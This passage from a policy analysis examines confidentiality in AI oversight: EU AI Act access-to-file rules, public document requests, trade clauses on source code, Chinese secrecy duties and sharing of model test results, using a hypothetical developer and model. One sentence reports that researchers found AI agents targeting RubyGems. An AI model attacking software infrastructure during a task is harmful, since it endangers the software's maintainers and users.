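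Outside experts have similar duties under the European Commission's implementing regulation. Before appointing an expert to test Heron, the Commission must assess how well the expert protects information. The expert must maintain that protection throughout the appointment, and the Commission can dismiss one who doesn't. The professional secrecy rule in the EU's founding treaties also binds experts, even after their work ends. The regulation sets no fine for an expert who leaks information, so any further penalty would have to come from a contract or another law.

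The Commission can have Larkfield switch off logging to keep the Commission's test questions secret from the company. But as the industry objected, this may also make a theft harder to trace. An independent body could address both concerns by keeping the logs and opening them only if someone suspected a theft.

#### When a company needs to see a rival's secrets

Suppose the Commission accuses Larkfield of testing Heron badly, and its evidence includes a test report from a hypothetical competitor, Calder. Larkfield can't defend itself without knowing what the report contains, but Calder doesn't want Larkfield to read it.

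The regulation solves this by letting Larkfield's advisers see more than Larkfield does. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, Larkfield can ask for every document they mention, with the secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the entire file without redactions, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They may not show the file to anyone at Larkfield. An adviser who takes a job with Larkfield or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

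The Commission can require Calder to mark each secret in its report, justify keeping it confidential, and supply a redacted version with a short description of every cut. If Calder misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects one of Calder's confidentiality claims, Calder has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives Calder a little time to go to court.

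This should work well for training methods, since a lawyer who leaked them would risk a career for little gain. It may be less secure for exploits, because a law firm's computers may be much easier to break into than Larkfield's. The Commission can require advisers to read some documents only on its premises, and should do so for anything an attacker could use. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from the advisers if the likely harm to Calder outweighs the document's importance to Larkfield's defence.

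#### When the regulator is hacked

Confidentiality rules restrict what officials can disclose, but they don't prevent outsiders from stealing information. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. The hackers obtained documents from the companies' application, and some of the stolen material appeared online the next month. The agency said the hackers had altered part of the leaked material in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

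No comparable leak from the AI Office appears to have become public, but its formal powers are only four months old. The office becomes a more attractive target as it collects more information, because a thief could find several companies' secrets in one place. It can best protect the most dangerous items by not holding them. For example, officials who test Heron on Larkfield's hardware can record that an exploit worked without taking a copy of the exploit or the weights back to Brussels.

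### Public requests for EU documents

A 2001 EU regulation gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents from EU institutions. Officials normally examine each document and release whatever they can. They may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the document.

The internal rules that the European Commission (2024) adopted in December 2024 let it skip much of this. The Commission now presumes that disclosure would do harm for certain categories of document, and applicants must show an overriding public interest without having seen the document. The categories include procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's law on the largest digital companies) "and comparable administrative procedures". The rules don't mention the AI Act, but an investigation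 that can end in a fine for a technology company looks comparable.

Privacy International objects in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that no court had recognised such a presumption for either law. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, took the Commission to court over the new rules in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

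#### The dispute over X's risk report

A dispute over the social media platform X suggests how a request for a Model Report might go. X sent the Commission its first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act in September 2023, and a journalist requested it two weeks later. The Commission refused, then refused again on review. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case in May with a finding of maladministration. The journalist still didn't have the full report, more than two and a half years after requesting it, because the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to release anything. X had meanwhile published a redacted version, as the law required.

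The Commission argued that if X didn't respond to a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves which passages were sensitive. The Ombudsman replied that by this logic no document from an outside company could ever be released. The Ombudsman also rejected the Commission's claim that an interest in checking X's compliance is private, a claim that is hard to accept when the risks in question affect a large part of the population.

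A journalist asking for Heron's Model Report would probably have a weaker case. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the argument that platforms must eventually publish their risk assessments, so they can't expect everything in them to stay secret. The AI Act has no such publication rule for Model Reports. It also has its own procedure for access to the file, which the Commission could cite as a reason to refuse access to everyone else.

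The Commission's rules allow it to refuse a request that would require creating a new document, including one that compiles information from several existing documents. A journalist's request for the number of systemic-risk models that companies have notified could therefore fail if no existing document gives that number.

Court cases can also keep documents from the public. In February 2026, the EU's General Court rejected a request by a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's then owner, to see documents on the company's designation under the Digital Markets Act. Comte (2026) reports that the judges applied the exception for court proceedings because ByteDance had challenged the designation. If Larkfield challenged Heron's classification in court, the public might similarly lose access to documents about it during the case.

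### How trade agreements narrowed access to source code

Trade agreements also protect companies. Article 207 of the EU's agreement with the United Kingdom, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces, forbids either side to require access to the source code of software owned by a company from the other side. There are exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that enforce online safety laws, provided that the regulators guard against leaks.

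*Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) traces such clauses to complaints that some countries, including China, made foreign companies disclose valuable technology in exchange for market access. The EU, Japan, the UK and the US are not accused of this, but they put the clause in their agreements with one another partly to strengthen their position in later negotiations with other countries.

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, had already warned that these clauses could hinder AI regulation. On 26 January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Irion presented a study on the problem to members of the European Parliament and the Commission, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

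Irion later used a freedom of information request to obtain internal Commission documents, which became the basis for Euractiv's report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. The passages that Most Favoured Nation quotes from it describe a note of 9 April 2021, in which the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act:

- outside auditors would no longer get "full" access to source code, and would get access only to assess whether a high-risk system complied;
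- national authorities that check products on the market would also lose "full" access;
- both would have to keep the code confidential.

The Commission made all these changes before publishing the draft later that month.

In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the European Commission for its trade department's documents on the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* describes how the Commission identified 14 documents and withheld all or part of four, mainly because releasing them might weaken the EU's position in trade talks. The Commission released more of them in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force and too late to affect the debate on it.

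#### Whether the clauses protect frontier models

So far the effect on frontier models seems small. The 2021 changes concerned only high-risk systems, and the Commission can now request a general-purpose model's source code and weights.

Officials also need source code less than they need the model. They could read all the code that runs Heron without learning that a debugger triples its hacking score. Tech Policy Press' *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*, which criticises the agreement's source code clause, likewise points out that an audit needs records of how the system behaved as well as the code.

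It is less clear whether the clauses cover weights. Irion notes that the agreements don't define source code and that the term's ordinary meaning may include machine-generated code. Weights are a list of numbers rather than a program, so the clauses probably don't cover them, but a company would have good reason to argue that they do.

In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) worries about the EU's newer agreements with Singapore and Korea. The agreements contain exceptions for public authorities, but the paper argues that such exceptions often fail in practice, which could leave regulators unable to audit AI systems. Irion goes further, arguing that laws requiring conformity assessments or standardised interfaces would be inconsistent with the clauses. Sanchez-Graells calls that "debatable" in *Protecting procurement's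 AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements*.

None of these agreements is with the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. A developer might try to use one by having a subsidiary in London or Singapore own its code, but it would normally still need the British or Singaporean government to bring a dispute against the EU. The greater danger is that officials weaken a rule to avoid a dispute, as they did in April 2021 before anyone had complained.

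### Secrecy duties in China

When officials inspect a company's service, Article 19 of China's 2023 Generative AI Measures requires the company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The same article requires everyone who takes part in the inspection or the security assessment to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential.

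The article lists no exceptions, but it only forbids officials to leak information or provide it to others *unlawfully*, so they can pass it on wherever another law permits. For example, China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Beiyan therefore can't tell from the Measures alone which agencies might receive its file.

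Users who saw the list of blocked keywords in Beiyan's file would know which words to avoid to get round the filters, and a competitor could use Beiyan's test questions to train its own chatbot. The duty of secrecy covers outside testing organisations as well as officials, but the lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise didn't know who those organisations were. If one of these organisations also worked for a rival, Beiyan might never find out. Larkfield, by contrast, can object to an expert the Commission appoints.

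#### What foreign companies fear

Foreign companies have long worried about handing technology to Chinese authorities. Irion quotes a complaint that government bodies use registration, certification and approval procedures to request sensitive information they don't seem to need, and sometimes source code. In 2015, after foreign governments and business groups protested, China's banking regulator suspended rules that would have made banks' technology suppliers submit their source code. Since 2020, the Foreign Investment Law has forbidden officials to use administrative means to force foreign investors to transfer technology, and has required officials to keep their trade secrets confidential.

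This is good evidence that Chinese authorities have asked for too much, but not that the CAC leaks what it gets. No leak from a generative AI filing appears to have become public. The documents Bit Wise lists don't include source code or weights, so a foreign company that filed a chatbot would probably expose its training data and content rules more than its model.

Still, a company that discovers a leak might not report it, because it would have to accuse the authority that decides whether its next service can launch. The lack of public complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the secrecy duty works.

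### Whether secrecy makes reports more honest

Companies want secrecy for their own sake, but regulators may benefit from it too. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Larkfield knows things about Heron that would embarrass it or help its rivals.
2. If it expects publication, it will leave them out or describe them vaguely.
3. If it trusts officials to keep them secret, it will include them.
4. Officials will use the fuller report well enough to make up for the loss of outside readers.

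There is some evidence for the second and third steps. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much AI was accelerating its research but wouldn't let METR publish them. The Commission made a similar argument about X, saying that disclosure would undermine the purpose of risk reporting and the Commission's dialogue with the platform.

The European Ombudsman considered this unlikely, because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and the Commission can fine those that don't. That is a good reason to expect a company to submit a report, but a weaker reason to expect the report to be forthcoming. The threat of a fine can stop Larkfield from lying about its score, but it can't easily make Larkfield volunteer that its own engineers think the test was too easy.

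Critics of secrecy reply that outsiders can't check a secret report. Officials overlook mistakes, especially when there are few officials, and outsiders might catch some of what they miss. Independent researchers, for example, revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials have read a secret report, or whether officials noticed a problem and decided to do nothing.

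A simple calculation shows where the two sides really disagree. Suppose an official has a 50% chance of noticing that Larkfield's testers left out the debugger. If Larkfield publishes the same report and 20 outsiders read it, each with an independent 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one person notices is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.94.

But publication might lead Larkfield to leave out the list of tools, and then nobody could notice. Publication would still do better than secrecy unless the chance of that exceeded

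1 − 0.5 / 0.94 ≈ 0.47.

On these assumptions, secrecy is better only if publication would make companies hide the relevant fact about half the time. That rate seems too high for the list of tools, which reveals little to competitors or attackers, but it may well be realistic for an engineer's private doubts. It therefore makes sense to publish some parts of a report and keep others confidential.

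#### What the public gets under the Code

The Code already divides reports roughly this way. Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's safety chapter, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, leaving out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment.

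But companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they make that judgement first. The measure also sets no deadline. Larkfield could publish a paragraph saying that Heron had performed below the company's hacking tier and that several layers of safeguards protected it. This would arguably count as a high-level description, but an outsider couldn't tell from it that the testers had left out the debugger.

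Experience with the training-data summaries that the Act requires from all providers suggests that companies will use this freedom. In August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported finding 39 summaries and judged that 20 more were missing, not counting models whose providers have until 2027 to publish them.

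They graded 38 of the summaries, and most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many were hard to find. The Commission asks in its template which websites a company has crawled (copied automatically), but no provider named specific sites. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which version, so readers couldn't work out which pages were in the data. In one summary, Microsoft described what it "may" do to filter illegal content, but not what it had done.

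The figure of 20 is less certain than the 39 because it depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers acknowledge that one summary might legally cover both if Sol is based on Luna, though they plan to treat such models as separate in future. They also assigned the grades themselves, and their analysis was preliminary. But the absence of any named websites doesn't depend on the grades, nor does the finding that MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary they could find.

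The audit supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Companies wrote vaguely when they knew competitors and copyright lawyers would read the documents. But because the documents were public, a small group of outsiders could point out the gaps within days, which nobody outside the AI Office can do for Model Reports.

It would be better to publish the conditions of each test and keep the dangerous results confidential. Larkfield would have to tell the public which version of Heron it tested, which tools Heron had and how many attempts it was given. The AI Office would also receive, in confidence, descriptions of the exploits, the training methods and the engineers' doubts. Outsiders could then notice that the debugger was missing without learning how to attack a hospital, and Larkfield could be frank with the AI Office about the rest.

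### What governments may pass to each other

If Heron can break into hospital networks, authorities outside Brussels will want to know. Within the EU, information goes through the AI Office. According to the European Commission's transparency chapter, a national authority can ask the AI Office to request a signatory's model documentation, but only when the authority strictly needs it for its supervisory work.

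Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the foreign body that could make the best use of Heron's test results, but the article's limit to *regulatory* authorities, read literally, might prevent the Commission from sending it a confidential report. As the chairs of the Code's safety chapter noted, the Institute has no regulation to enforce. The CAC is clearly a regulator, so it would meet that requirement, but an adequate confidentiality arrangement with it is hard to imagine at present.

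Larkfield could still send the report to the British institute itself or agree to let the AI Office do so. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could tell other governments that a new model can exploit a certain kind of hospital software, so that they could start repairs. It could do this without naming Larkfield or saying how the exploit works.

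The Code's chairs want the AI Office to draw much more actively on companies' information in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets and security. Combined figures would often be enough for these discussions. If five companies reported that their best models had doubled their hacking scores in six months, other governments could prepare without seeing any single company's report.

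#### Classified channels

Governments could protect the most dangerous findings with the systems they already use for military and intelligence secrets, as Pistillo and Stix propose for early signs of dangerous capabilities. The EU already has legal channels for this through its agreements on protecting classified information with the United States, in place since 2007, and the United Kingdom, in place since the end of 2020.

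However, classifying information limits who can work with it. Under European Commission rules, only staff with a security clearance from their home country can read documents classified EU Confidential or above. If only 5 of 20 testers had clearance, classifying Heron's results would leave a quarter of the team to do the work. It would also stop the AI Office from consulting most outside experts. These limits are probably justified for an exploit that could shut down power stations, but not for the number of attempts in a test, even if both appear on the same page. Officials should therefore classify individual passages instead of whole reports.

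#### When a company's home state forbids disclosure

If Larkfield were American and had tested Heron with classified questions about nuclear weapons, the Code would let it black out the parts of its Model Report that US national security law required it to. But the Act's provisions on formal requests for information and access contain no matching exception. If the AI Office formally demanded the test results, Larkfield would have to refuse and face a fine in Europe, comply and face prosecution in America, or leave the EU market.

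Chinese companies could face a broader version of the problem. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office may count as one because it investigates breaches and imposes fines, so Beiyan would be wise to seek approval before answering its requests. The ban covers any data stored in China, not only secrets or information about weapons. If Beiyan sold its model in the EU and Chinese officials refused permission, the AI Office might not receive even ordinary test results stored in China.

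No report appears to have caused a public dispute of this kind yet. The closest case is the US order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's most advanced models, but it concerned access to the models rather than a report.

The AI Office can do little to override a foreign secrecy law, but it could make the exception harder to abuse. An official who receives a blacked-out page can't tell whether the company removed nuclear secrets or just an embarrassing score. The implementing regulation already lets the Commission demand a short, harmless description of every redaction once it has opened proceedings over a fine. The Code could require the same for Model Reports, along with the name of the law that forbids disclosure. Larkfield would then have to state that it had removed the results of a nuclear-related test under a particular American law. The AI Office could ask the US government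 to confirm this and to say, through the classified channel if necessary, whether Heron had crossed the tier.
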